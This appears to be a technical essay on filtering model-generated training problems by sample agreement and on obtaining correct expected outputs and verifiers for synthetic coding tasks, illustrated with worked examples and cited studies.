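A hypothetical pool contains 1,000 problems. On 500 easy ones, each sample is correct with probability 0.9. On 300 hard ones, each sample is correct with probability 0.5, and the wrong answers vary so much that none reaches the pass mark. On another 100, a shared error leads each sample to the same wrong answer with probability 0.8. The last 100 are ambiguous and have two readings, each followed by half of the samples. The table gives the expected number of problems kept under each of four pass marks.

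| Problems | In the pool | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 agree | 8 of 8 agree | 75% of unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 497 | 481 | 215 | 500 |
| Hard | 300 | 109 | 43 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared error | 100 | 94 | 80 | 17 | 100 |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 73 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 773 | 633 | 234 | 600 |

Requiring six of eight samples to agree cuts hard problems from 30% of the set to 7% and raises shared errors from 10% to 13%. The 43 remaining hard problems passed by luck, because their correct answer appeared at least six times when the average was four. With unlimited samples, each answer's observed share would match its true share. No hard problem would then reach the 75% threshold, but every shared error would, and shared errors would make up 17% of the set.

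Suppose that half of the labels on ambiguous problems are wrong, and that the remaining fifth of the samples on shared-error problems are correct. Taking a single answer to each of the 1,000 problems would then give about 330 wrong labels, or 33%. Taking the majority label of eight samples and keeping every problem would give about 156, or 15.6%. The six-of-eight filter keeps 633 problems, of which about 94 have wrong labels, or 14.9%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the vote, and discarding the other 367 problems lowers the error rate by less than one percentage point.

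Requiring all eight answers to agree cuts shared errors to 7% of the set, but only because the model repeats its mistake less reliably (0.8) than it solves easy problems (0.9). If the wrong answer had probability 0.95, tightening the requirement from six of eight to eight of eight would raise the share of shared errors from 15% to 23%.

The group sizes and probabilities are invented, and real problems don't fall into four neat groups. An ambiguous problem belongs with the shared errors when nearly every sample is based on the same interpretation, as in the problem about meetings. The calculation also assumes that the samples for a given problem are independent, and that the program recognises equal answers written in different ways.

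The most questionable assumption is that wrong answers to the same hard problem usually differ. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights, on five benchmarks and 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Suppose each hard problem in the pool had one wrong answer that the model gave with probability 0.4. The six-of-eight filter would then pass about 15 of these problems with that wrong label and 43 with the right one, so about a quarter of the surviving hard problems would be mislabeled.

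### Mistakes that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common the problems in the third row of the table are, using two sets of factual questions, one on science and one on trivia. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and drew 15 more at random. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted a self-consistent error. As models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama families grew from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, their other errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. An agreement filter therefore catches a smaller proportion of a larger model's errors.

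Tan and colleagues then tested whether disagreement among samples could separate wrong answers from right ones. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The disagreement measure scored 0.82 to 0.92 on ordinary errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores follow almost by definition, since they selected self-consistent errors for having no disagreement, so the count by model size is more informative.

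Those models are old now, and recalling a fact is different from solving a problem. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and on calculations from company accounts. They mostly altered the question, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, instead of sampling one prompt repeatedly. They then compared the answers to the original and three variants, and counted a consistency score of 0.8 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, as agreement. The table shows all 23,170 observations.

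| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, kept | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Disagreement, rejected | 1,577 | 801 |

A filter with this pass mark lowers the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The odds of an error were about eight times higher among the rejected items than among those that passed. But 60% of the errors still pass, and two-thirds of the rejected items had the right answer. In 77.7% of the errors that passed, every variant produced the same wrong answer.

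Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 only reduced these consistent errors from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations. Part of the reason may be that each score is based on four answers and can take only a few values, so most changes to the threshold have no effect. The results cover only one field. They also come from a few hundred questions repeated in many altered forms, so the 23,170 observations provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

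### Voting on problems the model usually gets wrong

As with votes among program versions, extra samples can make the result worse. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) states that as samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so accuracy on any single problem approaches 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, if a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost never be right, which is worse than using a single sample.

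*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. A vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses were mostly smaller than the gains. A question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time can lose at most five points, while one that it answers correctly 40% of the time, with its wrong answers scattered, can gain up to 60. Counting harmed questions makes voting look worse than it is, because the count includes every loss, however small. Voting still makes sense for someone who wants the best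 available label for each problem.

The figures below show how often the majority label was right on questions with high agreement, which are more relevant to a dataset builder.

| Share of samples behind the majority label | Qwen: questions | Qwen: label right | Llama: questions | Llama: label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
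| 75% or more | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

A 75% agreement threshold would keep 59 questions with Qwen, 28 of them wrongly labeled. With Llama it would keep 35, 25 of them wrongly labeled, with labels no more accurate overall than those it rejects. Bahuguna also tried accepting the majority answer from the first eight samples when at least 75% of them agreed, and continuing to 64 samples otherwise. This saved computation, and accuracy was almost the same as with 64 samples for every question.

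These are among the worst conditions for the filter. Both models are small and have no separate reasoning mode, and Llama scores barely above the 25% that guessing would give. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be tempting, and with only three per question, wrong answers can easily agree. Bahuguna tried to add reasoning models but could not afford their long answers, and does not explain why agreement worked so badly. The finance results suggest that when a strong model answers questions it mostly gets right, well over 90% of the items that pass the filter have correct labels. A pipeline that asks a model for problems at the edge of its ability falls between the finance and GPQA results, and closer to the GPQA results as the problems get harder.

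### Strict or loose pass marks

If a strict pass mark removes mostly hard problems with correct answers, a model trained on the remaining data should perform worse. Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FLAMES*. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 150,000 mathematics problems, and a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, solved each one three times. The researchers applied several filters and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on the remaining problems and answers. The scores below are averages over GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. For the last column, the researchers cut every dataset to the size of the smallest.

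| Rule | Problems kept | Score with all kept problems | Score with 45,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| At least two agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Keep everything, use the first solution | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Keep everything, use a majority solution if there is one, otherwise the first | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

The strictest filter gave the lowest score. The last rule, which uses the vote to choose a solution but never to reject a problem, gave the highest, and the 1,000-problem example also supports this approach. With training sets of equal size, the four rules scored within 0.7 points of one another, so the agreed answers were hardly better training material, item for item, than the first ones generated.

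Every model in the comparison trained for five passes over its data, so the one with 150,000 problems received more than three times as many updates as the one with 45,000. Part of the larger dataset's advantage may come from this longer training.

Seegmiller and colleagues also asked a model directly whether each problem was solvable. This kept 70,000 problems and scored 71.2 with the first solution, worse than using no filter. When they ran the same check on the human-written MATH test set, it rejected 30% of the problems, including half of the problems at the highest difficulty level.

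*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) gives further support for loose filtering. The researchers trained a model to judge answers to questions about images, using pairs of a better and a worse answer. One version used the majority answer from 16 samples as the better answer, and the other used a known correct answer. The majority version scored 8.6% higher on one benchmark and 9.5% higher on another, even though some of its majority answers must have been wrong. Majority voting also yielded more training pairs, but cutting them to the same number as in the other version removed only part of the advantage.

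Both experiments used the answers as fine-tuning examples. A wrong final answer can follow mostly sound reasoning, and a model that imitates that reasoning still learns something. Wrong labels do more harm in RLVR, so results from fine-tuning don't settle how strict a filter for RLVR should be.

### Matching the problem writer's own answer

Many pipelines already have another answer to each problem, the one the writer produced with the question. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses this answer in place of a pass mark. Qwen3-4B reasons about two example questions, writes a new one and works out the answer. It then solves the new question several times without seeing its earlier work, and the method keeps the problem only if the majority answer matches the writer's original answer.

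Yu and colleagues argue that the writer has more information than a solver, because its context includes the whole process of constructing the problem. They tested the rule by training Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR on each version of the dataset and averaging its scores on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Filter | Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| At least half of the samples agree | 4,034 | 55.1 |
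| Majority label matches the writer's answer | 2,926 | 57.2 |

Here stricter filtering helped, even though it left fewer problems. When the researchers cut all versions to 893 problems, answer matching still scored highest, at 54.2, against about 53 for the simple majority and 50.9 for no filter. This differs from Seegmiller and colleagues' result, plausibly because in RLVR a model makes new attempts at the same problem on every pass, so losing problems does less harm and wrong labels do more. The scores average over 16 answers to each test question, not over repeated training runs, so a gap of one or two points could be due to chance.

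In the 1,000-problem pool, if the solver samples enough answers for the majority label to be stable and the writer is no more reliable than one more sample, the writer's answer matches that label on 450 easy problems, 150 hard ones, 80 with a shared error and 50 ambiguous ones. Hard problems make up 21% of these matches instead of 7%, because a correct answer with a 50% share can win a vote without reaching a pass mark of 75%. But shared errors still make up 11%, slightly more than in the original pool.

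If instead the writer is always right, all 300 hard problems survive and every shared error disappears. How close a real pipeline comes to this depends on how the writer gets its answer. A writer that picks the roots 3 and 5 and multiplies out (*x* − 3)(*x* − 5) to get *x*² − 8*x* + 15 = 0 has the answer before the question exists, so it can't make a solver's factorising mistakes. In the prompt that Yu and colleagues print, however, the model writes the question first and then solves it step by step, so its answer is closer to one more sample from the solver.

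The rule also works only if the model writing the problems is good at solving them. In a version where Qwen3-4B wrote the question and the answer with no reasoning in between, only 646 of 5,000 answers matched the majority label, and a model trained on those problems scored 45.1. Some of the rejected problems were good, because the fault was often in Qwen3-4B's answer rather than the question.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) adds a second test. The writer must reach its own answer again in a fresh context, and then once more after paraphrasing the question. This should catch questions whose answers depend on the exact wording, but it is less effective against mistakes the model makes consistently. In 68.5% of the consistent errors that Zhang and colleagues found by paraphrasing, the wrong answer was the same in every version.

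### Comparing the two leading answers

Whether a problem meets a pass mark depends only on the share of the most frequent answer. Suppose a model answers two problems 12 times each, and the votes split 7 to 5 on the first and 5, 3, 2 and 2 on the second. The leading answer has a larger share on the first problem, but two more votes for the other answer would have produced a tie, and an even split between two answers often means that the problem has two readings.

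Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, therefore compare the two leading answers in their system DiagEvo, in which one model writes mathematics questions for another to practise on. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the two most frequent answers, a problem stays only if *p*₁ lies between a lower and an upper limit and

*p*₁ ≥ 1.6 × *p*₂.

The upper limit removes problems that are too easy to teach anything. The second condition rejects the 7–5 split (ratio 1.4) and accepts the 5–3–2–2 split (ratio 1.67), as long as 42% is above the lower limit.

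This condition matters only when the pass mark is low. If the leading answer has 62% of the votes, no rival can have more than 38%, so the ratio between them is already above 1.6. With six of eight votes, it is at least 3. A builder who lowers the pass mark to keep hard problems can use the condition to remove some of the ambiguous ones, but only some. When two readings each have probability 0.5, 12 samples split 8 to 4 or more unevenly 39% of the time, and those problems meet the condition.

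More samples would help, but a narrow lead requires many. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if a problem has two possible answers and the model prefers one by a margin γ, a vote over *K* samples returns the preferred answer with probability at least 1 − e^(−*K*γ²/2). Guaranteeing 99% takes 58 samples at a margin of 0.4 and nearly 3,700 at a margin of 0.05. Rejecting problems with close votes takes much less computation than resolving them, and the preferred answer may be wrong anyway.

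In training, adding the comparison to the limits on *p*₁ raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 points, to 72.3. Wei and colleagues also measured how often the solver's majority labels were correct on 200 questions with human-checked answers. With only the limits on *p*₁, label accuracy fell from 83% after one round of training to 65% after five. Adding a record of past mistakes to guide the question writer raised fifth-round accuracy to 72%, and adding the comparison as well raised it to 75%. The last gain is six questions in 200, so it is weak evidence that the comparison improves label accuracy. The decline over rounds arises from repeatedly training the model on its own majority labels.

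### Errors held by nearly all samples

Suppose a weak model is asked two separate questions: how many whole numbers there are from 11 to 50, and how many there are from 10 to 50, counting both ends. The correct answers are 40 and 41. The model subtracts correctly and remembers to add one on the first problem, but nearly always forgets on the second. It answers 40 in 19 of 20 samples on each problem.

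Every rule in this section is calculated from the answers, so none can keep the first problem and reject the second when their vote counts are the same. In both, 19 of 20 answers agree, which meets any threshold short of unanimity, and the second most common answer has one vote. If the problem writer makes the same slip, its answer will match too. Paraphrasing the problem is unlikely to change the result because the wording did not cause the slip.

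Agreement can still be useful across a whole dataset if the model's answers tend to agree more when the most common one is right. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) measures this as the probability that a random problem on which the most common answer is right shows more agreement than a random problem on which it is wrong. If agreement is equally high on both kinds of problem, the probability is one half, and agreement separates good labels from bad no better than chance. On the GPQA questions, Qwen's answers agreed somewhat more when the most common one was right, but Llama's did not.

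The model's confidence in each answer adds little to a majority vote. Bahuguna recorded the probabilities that Qwen gave to the answer letters. Answers that disagreed with the majority typically had probabilities just as high as those that agreed, with odds of hundreds of millions to one in favour of the chosen letter. Among samples for the same question, those with higher probabilities were not detectably more likely to be right. Althoubi tried weighting votes by confidence in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

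A second model family can add information, but how much is uncertain. When Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Errors overlapped far more among the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 common items, where independent failures would have produced about 45. At those rates, each model failed on roughly two-thirds of the items that the other got wrong. This overlap is not directly comparable to the 9.6% figure, because two models can both be wrong without giving the same answer. But both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 282 items, so asking either one again would not have revealed the error.

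## Getting expected outputs that do not copy the solution's mistake

Programming problems give a dataset builder more to check than final answers do, because a program can run on any number of inputs. A short script can produce thousands of lists or graphs that meet a problem's constraints, but each test also needs a correct expected output. Software engineers call the difficulty of determining that output the oracle problem, and the source of the output a test oracle. The review *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) explains that oracles are harder to produce than inputs because they have to capture what the code is meant to do, not merely what it does.

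Suppose the problem is to return the fewest coins that add up to a given amount, with coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A model's solution always takes the largest coin that fits.

```python
def fewest_coins(amount):
    count = 0
    for coin in (4, 3, 1):
        count += amount // coin
        amount %= coin
    return count
```

For an amount of 6, this program takes coins of 4, 1 and 1 and returns 3, but the correct answer is 2, using two coins worth 3 each. It makes the same error on 10, 14 and every fourth amount after that, and it is right on all the others. Whether the tests catch the error depends on where their expected outputs come from.

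### Recording what the solution returns

The easiest method is to run the candidate solution on each input and save whatever it returns as the expected output. If the solution wrongly returns 3 for the input 6, the test for 6 will expect 3. The solution will pass every test, so passing is no evidence that it is correct. Recorded outputs are useful in regression testing, where engineers want to know whether a later change alters existing behaviour.

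A model that writes tests from the code can also copy the code's mistakes into the tests. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, examined 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects. They planted small faults in the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. They then gave a language model the old code and the faulty new code and had it write a test, with up to six turns to make the test pass on the faulty version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they enforced the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed it. The rest gave the same result on both versions.

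This imbalance is almost inevitable because existing tools accept a test only if it passes on the code they are given. The study counts some fault-revealing tests only because the researchers also kept attempts that still failed after six turns. A dataset pipeline that revises or drops every test that fails on the solution has the same bias.

### Asking a model for the output

A model can instead work out each expected output itself from the problem statement. This takes one short answer per test, and the output can differ from the solution's. The typical failure is a calculation mistake, because the model has to reason through what a program would simply compute.

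Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, measured how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, wrote correct programs and correct tests. On MBPP problems, 38.6% of its programs were correct but only 18.6% of its test sets. One test from an early round of their training gave the expected number of whole minutes in 3,781 seconds as 3 instead of 63. Step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over several predictions raised the share of correct test sets to 31.4%. But using these better tests to choose among several programs gave an accuracy of 35.0%, lower than the 38.6% the model achieved without tests.

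Stronger models do much better on simple functions. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) collected five solutions of varying quality to each problem and had models write ten tests per problem. Tests by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, ranked the correct solution first on 88.2% of problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and on 79.9% of those from MBPP. However, a wrong expected output does less harm to ranking than to filtering. If no solution returns that output, the ranking doesn't change, but a filter that requires every test to pass rejects every correct program.

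Predicted outputs can be almost useless on contest problems. While building *rStar-Coder* (2025), a dataset of 418,000 such problems, Microsoft researchers tried having GPT-4o write inputs and outputs together, and only 12.7% of the outputs were right.

Predictions also become less independent if the model can see a solution. When Ficek and colleagues added a solution to the prompt, all the models wrote significantly worse tests, even though the prompt warned that the solution might be wrong. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) gives an example in which a model was shown buggy code and had to judge a correct test that expected a method to return the largest possible integer. The model rejected the test because the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code. Charoosaei and colleagues also cite a study in which basing tests on faulty code cut fault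 detection from 25% to about 14%.

Like KodCode, many other methods let the test writer see the solution. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 20 methods of generating oracles with language models, and 60% of them include the code under test in the prompt. Generating the expected outputs in a separate request that contains only the problem statement takes little more compute and prevents direct copying, but the test writer may still repeat the solution's mistake because of shared habits.

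### Letting many solutions vote

Voting gets expected outputs by running several solution programs instead of having the model calculate the outputs itself. As in N-version programming, the solutions all run on the same inputs, and the most common output becomes the expected one. Most of the effort goes into writing the solutions.

An early method, *CodeT* (2022), combined voting with predicted outputs. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) describes its steps. A model writes up to 500 tests for a short problem without seeing any solution, and a script runs every candidate program on every test. Programs that pass and fail the same tests form a group. Each group's rank depends on how many tests its programs pass and how many programs it contains, and the final answer comes from the top group.

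Suppose seven of ten programs for the coin problem take the largest coin first and the other three are correct. The two methods give different outputs on five of twenty tests, and four of those five tests expect the wrong programs' output. The seven wrong programs then pass 19 tests and the three correct ones pass 16. *CodeT* picks a program from the wrong group because that group is larger and passes more tests. It only picks one program from a pool, so the mistake affects a single answer and does not stay in a training set.

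*rStar-Coder* gets the expected outputs for its new problems by running several solutions and checking whether they agree, rather than having a model predict the outputs. GPT-4o received a human-written contest problem with its solution and wrote a new problem that requires similar skills. It also wrote a function that generates inputs of a chosen size, up to about 100,000 elements, and another that checks whether an input meets the constraints. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, then wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a script ran them on at least 50 inputs. If at least 60% of the solutions gave identical outputs on the whole set of inputs, the researchers accepted those outputs and the solutions that produced them. This method, which they call mutual verification, kept about 381,000 of 1.57 million new problems (24%), so QwQ-32B wrote about 66 long solutions for every problem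 kept.

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) set the expected output for each input by a vote among solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. It then split the tests in half and chose the solution that scored highest on the first half, with larger inputs counting for more, provided that the solution also came first or close to first on the second half. This check should remove solutions that did well on the first half by luck. But a solution that makes the same mistake as the majority does well on both halves, because voting produced the expected outputs in both.

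### When wrong solutions agree

Mutual verification relies on correct solutions giving the same outputs and wrong ones giving different outputs. Two programs with different mistakes, such as a wrong index in one and a missing empty-list case in the other, are very unlikely to give the same outputs on 50 different inputs. But programs that all take the largest coin first will match on any number of inputs, because they compute the same function. If 10 of the 16 solutions do this, they meet the 60% pass mark and about a quarter of the expected outputs are wrong.

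For problems based on harder contest problems, the Microsoft researchers lowered the pass mark to 40%, or 7 of 16 solutions. If each solution is correct with probability 0.5, this raises the chance that the correct group meets the pass mark from 23% to 77%. But if each solution has a 30% chance of containing a particular shared error, the chance that the group with that error meets the pass mark also rises, from 0.7% to about 18%. Because seven of 16 is not a majority, two groups with conflicting outputs could both meet the pass mark.

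The researchers report that 96.8% of the outputs from mutual verification were correct. They compared the majority output for each of 3,150 inputs, drawn from 64 of the human-written problems, with the output of a human-written solution. People had already solved and used those problems, and QwQ-32B may have seen some of them in training. The measurement includes none of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, which make up 91% of the dataset.

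The 96.8% is also a share of inputs, so the roughly 100 wrong outputs could all belong to two or three problems or be spread over all 64. If they are spread out, a reward that requires every test to pass would reject correct programs on most problems. However, the measurement used a plain majority on each input, so the pass mark applied to the real dataset should remove some of the errors.

Wu and colleagues tested more problems and varied the number of voters. On 500 human-written tasks from the TACO collection, with 20 inputs each, a vote among eight DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave the right output 94.7% of the time, compared with 94.4% for four solutions and 95.1% for sixteen. Going from four solutions to sixteen removed only about an eighth of the wrong outputs, which suggests that most of the remaining ones come from mistakes the solutions share. The solution chosen from eight candidates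 failed at least one true test on 15% of the tasks. The 7.85% error rate that Wu and colleagues quote for these solutions counts individual tests rather than tasks.

Replacing two of four R1 solutions with two from Qwen3-235B, a model from another family, raised the accuracy of their majority vote from 89.9% to 92.6% on the same tasks and inputs. This removed about a quarter of the wrong outputs without adding any solutions, and doubling the mixed group to eight raised accuracy only to 92.9%. The paper does not explain why four R1 solutions scored 94.4% in the other experiment. It also reports no vote among four Qwen3 solutions, so part of the gain may come from Qwen3 being the better solver.

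Wu and colleagues also had people inspect 150 of the synthetic tasks. The inspectors judged 90.0% of the tasks well defined and 87.3% to have correct expected outputs. Nearly all the wrong outputs came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying a format for input and output. The expected outputs for these tasks were empty, presumably because the solutions defined the function and printed nothing. Solutions that print nothing all agree, so a vote does not catch this error. The researchers added a filter for such tests, which would leave only about one task in the 150 with wrong outputs. That is surprisingly few, given that the same kind of vote gets about 5% of outputs wrong on human-written tasks. The inspectors may have missed errors, since it is hard to check the output of a contest problem by eye.

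*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often programs are wrong when they all seem to agree. Each of 16 models wrote ten programs for every MBPP and HumanEval task, and the researchers compared pairs of programs on 1,000 generated inputs. If a task has only one correct output for each input, any disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong. Disagreement revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. On tasks with no disagreement, an average of 19% of outputs were wrong on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Some of the MBPP errors may come from reasonable readings of an ambiguous description.

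Sampling more programs, or more varied ones, exposes more errors than adding inputs does. With GPT-4o on MBPP, going from ten programs to fifty increased the share of faulty tasks that Valentin and colleagues detected from 72% to 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes sampling more random, increased the share from 54% to 81%. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 increased it only from 68% to 74%.

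Well-chosen inputs can improve voting. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 64 programs vote on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. Voting on 16 of the benchmark's own inputs selected a correct program more often than voting on 64 random inputs. The researchers then trained a model to look for inputs on which two given programs give different outputs. With up to 512 inputs per problem, voting selected a correct program on 74.5% of the problems using the model's inputs, compared with 70.2% using random ones.

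A builder should not choose inputs because solutions agree on them. Wu and colleagues compared inputs that a model wrote directly with inputs from scripts that use a test-generation library. Solutions agreed less on the scripts' inputs (78.8% against 82.0%), but correct human-written solutions passed more of the resulting tests (87.9% against 77.4%). Taking inputs from outside the solver's model family may also help. Valentin and colleagues started from the benchmarks' own inputs because they suspected that a model's programs might look better on inputs written by the same model.

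### References that use a different method

A reference that gets its answers differently can correct a mistake that most of the voters share. The simplest is a human-written solution, which comes from outside the model family. For its 37,754 human-written problems, *rStar-Coder* ran the human solution on new inputs and recorded the outputs. This takes no more work than recording the candidate's own outputs. The method fails if the human solution has a bug that the original tests missed. It also cannot be used for newly written problems, and changing a constraint in an old problem may make its solution wrong.

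When no human solution exists, a slow program that tries every possibility can often take its place. *rStar-Coder* mentions earlier work that used exhaustive search in this way. For the coin problem, such a program is short:

```python
def fewest_coins_slow(amount):
    if amount == 0:
        return 0
    return 1 + min(fewest_coins_slow(amount - coin)
                   for coin in (1, 3, 4) if coin <= amount)
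```

This program tries every coin as the next one and returns 2 for an amount of 6. Each extra unit in the amount multiplies its running time by about 1.6, so it is practical only for small amounts. A builder can compare the fast solutions with it on many small inputs, then use one that always matches to produce the expected outputs for large inputs. This check will miss errors that appear only on large inputs.

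A language model can write the slow program too. A program that tries every possibility has no shortcut to get wrong, but it may still be based on a misreading of the problem. In the meetings problem, a program that counts the meetings in progress at every minute still needs a rule for when one meeting ends at 10 and another starts then, and the same model may choose the same rule in both programs.

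A property-based test needs no expected output. It runs a program on many generated inputs and checks a rule that every correct answer must satisfy. For example, combining a pile of coins worth *a* with a pile worth *b* makes *a* + *b*, so the fewest coins for *a* + *b* can never exceed the fewest for *a* plus the fewest for *b*. The program that takes the largest coin first breaks this rule, because it returns 1 for an amount of 3 and 3 for an amount of 6. Such rules usually let some wrong programs through, as this one does with a program that pays every amount in coins worth 1.

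For problems whose answers are easy to check, such as DeepSeek's trip plans, the rules can be complete. A checking program can then accept every valid plan instead of comparing each one with a single stored answer.

Language models can write useful properties, but some of the properties they write are wrong or trivial. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models often wrote properties that correct code violates, or trivial ones, such as that a function returns a value of the right type. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), Naziri, Qin and colleagues tried two property-writing systems on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports by other people. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136, so many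 of the properties described what the software was meant to do. Some of the 71 unconfirmed reports may be false alarms. A builder should therefore run a new property on programs known to be correct before using it to reject anything.

In answer-first construction, a script builds the problem from a chosen answer, as with the quadratic equation built from its roots. Each type of problem needs its own script, and the method works only where building a problem is easier than solving it. The main risk is that the chosen answer is not the only correct one, or not the best one. For example, a script that picks coins worth 4, 1 and 1 and then generates the problem of finding the fewest coins that make 6 would store 3 as the answer, which is the same mistake as before. The script needs either a proof that the chosen answer is the only correct one or a checker that accepts the alternatives.

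### Verifiers that reject unfamiliar solutions

Many tasks for agents, such as changing a customer's order or repairing software, can be completed in several ways, and a verifier for such a task has to recognise all of them. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 19 models write such verifiers, using 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. Each model was given the same information as a solver and wrote a verifier, which the researchers ran on hidden sets of valid and invalid solutions, 4,993 in total.

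Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. The benchmark's main score is equivalent to *J*, the average advantage of being correct. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.62, and GPT-6-astra had the highest. Averaged over models, the verifiers accepted 79% of valid solutions on tasks that only require the right tool calls, 40% on software repairs, and 28% on tasks where the verifier has to judge the interaction or the final state of an environment.

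In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution they were given. Running one correct solution would have exposed these verifiers. A pipeline that keeps only tasks solved at least once would remove them automatically, though it would also lose their tasks. It would not remove a verifier that accepts one kind of valid solution and rejects another.

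The models could test their verifiers on their own trial solutions before submitting the verifiers, but this did not prevent the errors. Yin and colleagues inspected 16 faulty verifiers by GPT-6-astra to find out why. In eight cases, no correct solution passed in the model's tests. One of these verifiers had to identify three office items in a shopping task, but its keyword list left out headphones, and it rejected all nine valid solutions.

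In the other eight cases, the trial solutions shared the verifier's mistaken assumption. One verifier, for a repair to the web framework Django, rejected changes to certain files that the task allowed solvers to edit. The model tested the verifier only with a repair to a different file, which passed. More trial solutions of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Invalid ones would not have either, because the verifier might reject them for the wrong reason and still appear to work.

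Yin and colleagues chose these 16 verifiers to explain known failures, so the even split is not evidence of how common each cause is. They suggest tracing every condition in a verifier back to the task's instructions and testing the verifier with solutions that differ in ways the instructions allow. They did not measure how well this works, but it addresses the cause of the failure in the Django case.

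### Choosing a source

The builder should take expected outputs from the most independent source that the problem allows. Outputs recorded from the candidate solution, or predicted by a model that has seen it, should never decide whether that solution is correct. A model's predictions from the problem statement alone are acceptable for short calculations that the model has been shown to get right. For everything else, the builder can use the first row of the table that fits the problem. No source can resolve an ambiguity in the problem statement, so the builder should clarify the wording first.

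| Type of problem | Source of the expected output | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, with a trusted solution | Run that solution on new inputs | Make sure the inputs meet the constraints |
| Answers are easy to check | A program that checks every stated condition | Run it on valid solutions of several different kinds |
| Easy to build from a known answer | Answer-first construction | Prove that no other answer is correct, or accept the others |
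| One correct output, and exhaustive search works on small inputs | A slow exhaustive program, written without sight of the solution | Ask a second model family for the outputs in boundary cases |
| One correct output, but exhaustive search is too slow | A vote across model families, on inputs that separate the programs, plus any known properties | Measure the vote's accuracy on similar problems with trusted answers |

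## Checking that the tests catch wrong programs

A test suite can have the correct expected output for every input and still accept wrong programs. In the coin problem, a solution that always takes the largest coin passes correct tests for every amount from 1 to 5, because its first mistake comes at 6. So even a builder who trusts the expected outputs has to check whether the inputs expose the mistakes solvers make.

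Test-suite adequacy is the degree to which a suite meets a set of goals, such as running every line of a program. Engineers measure it because they can't directly measure how many future mistakes the suite would catch. They use three main measures. Coverage is the share of a program that the tests run. The mutation score is the share of small planted faults that the tests detect. The third measure is how many real mistakes the tests reject in a collection of incorrect programs written by people or models.

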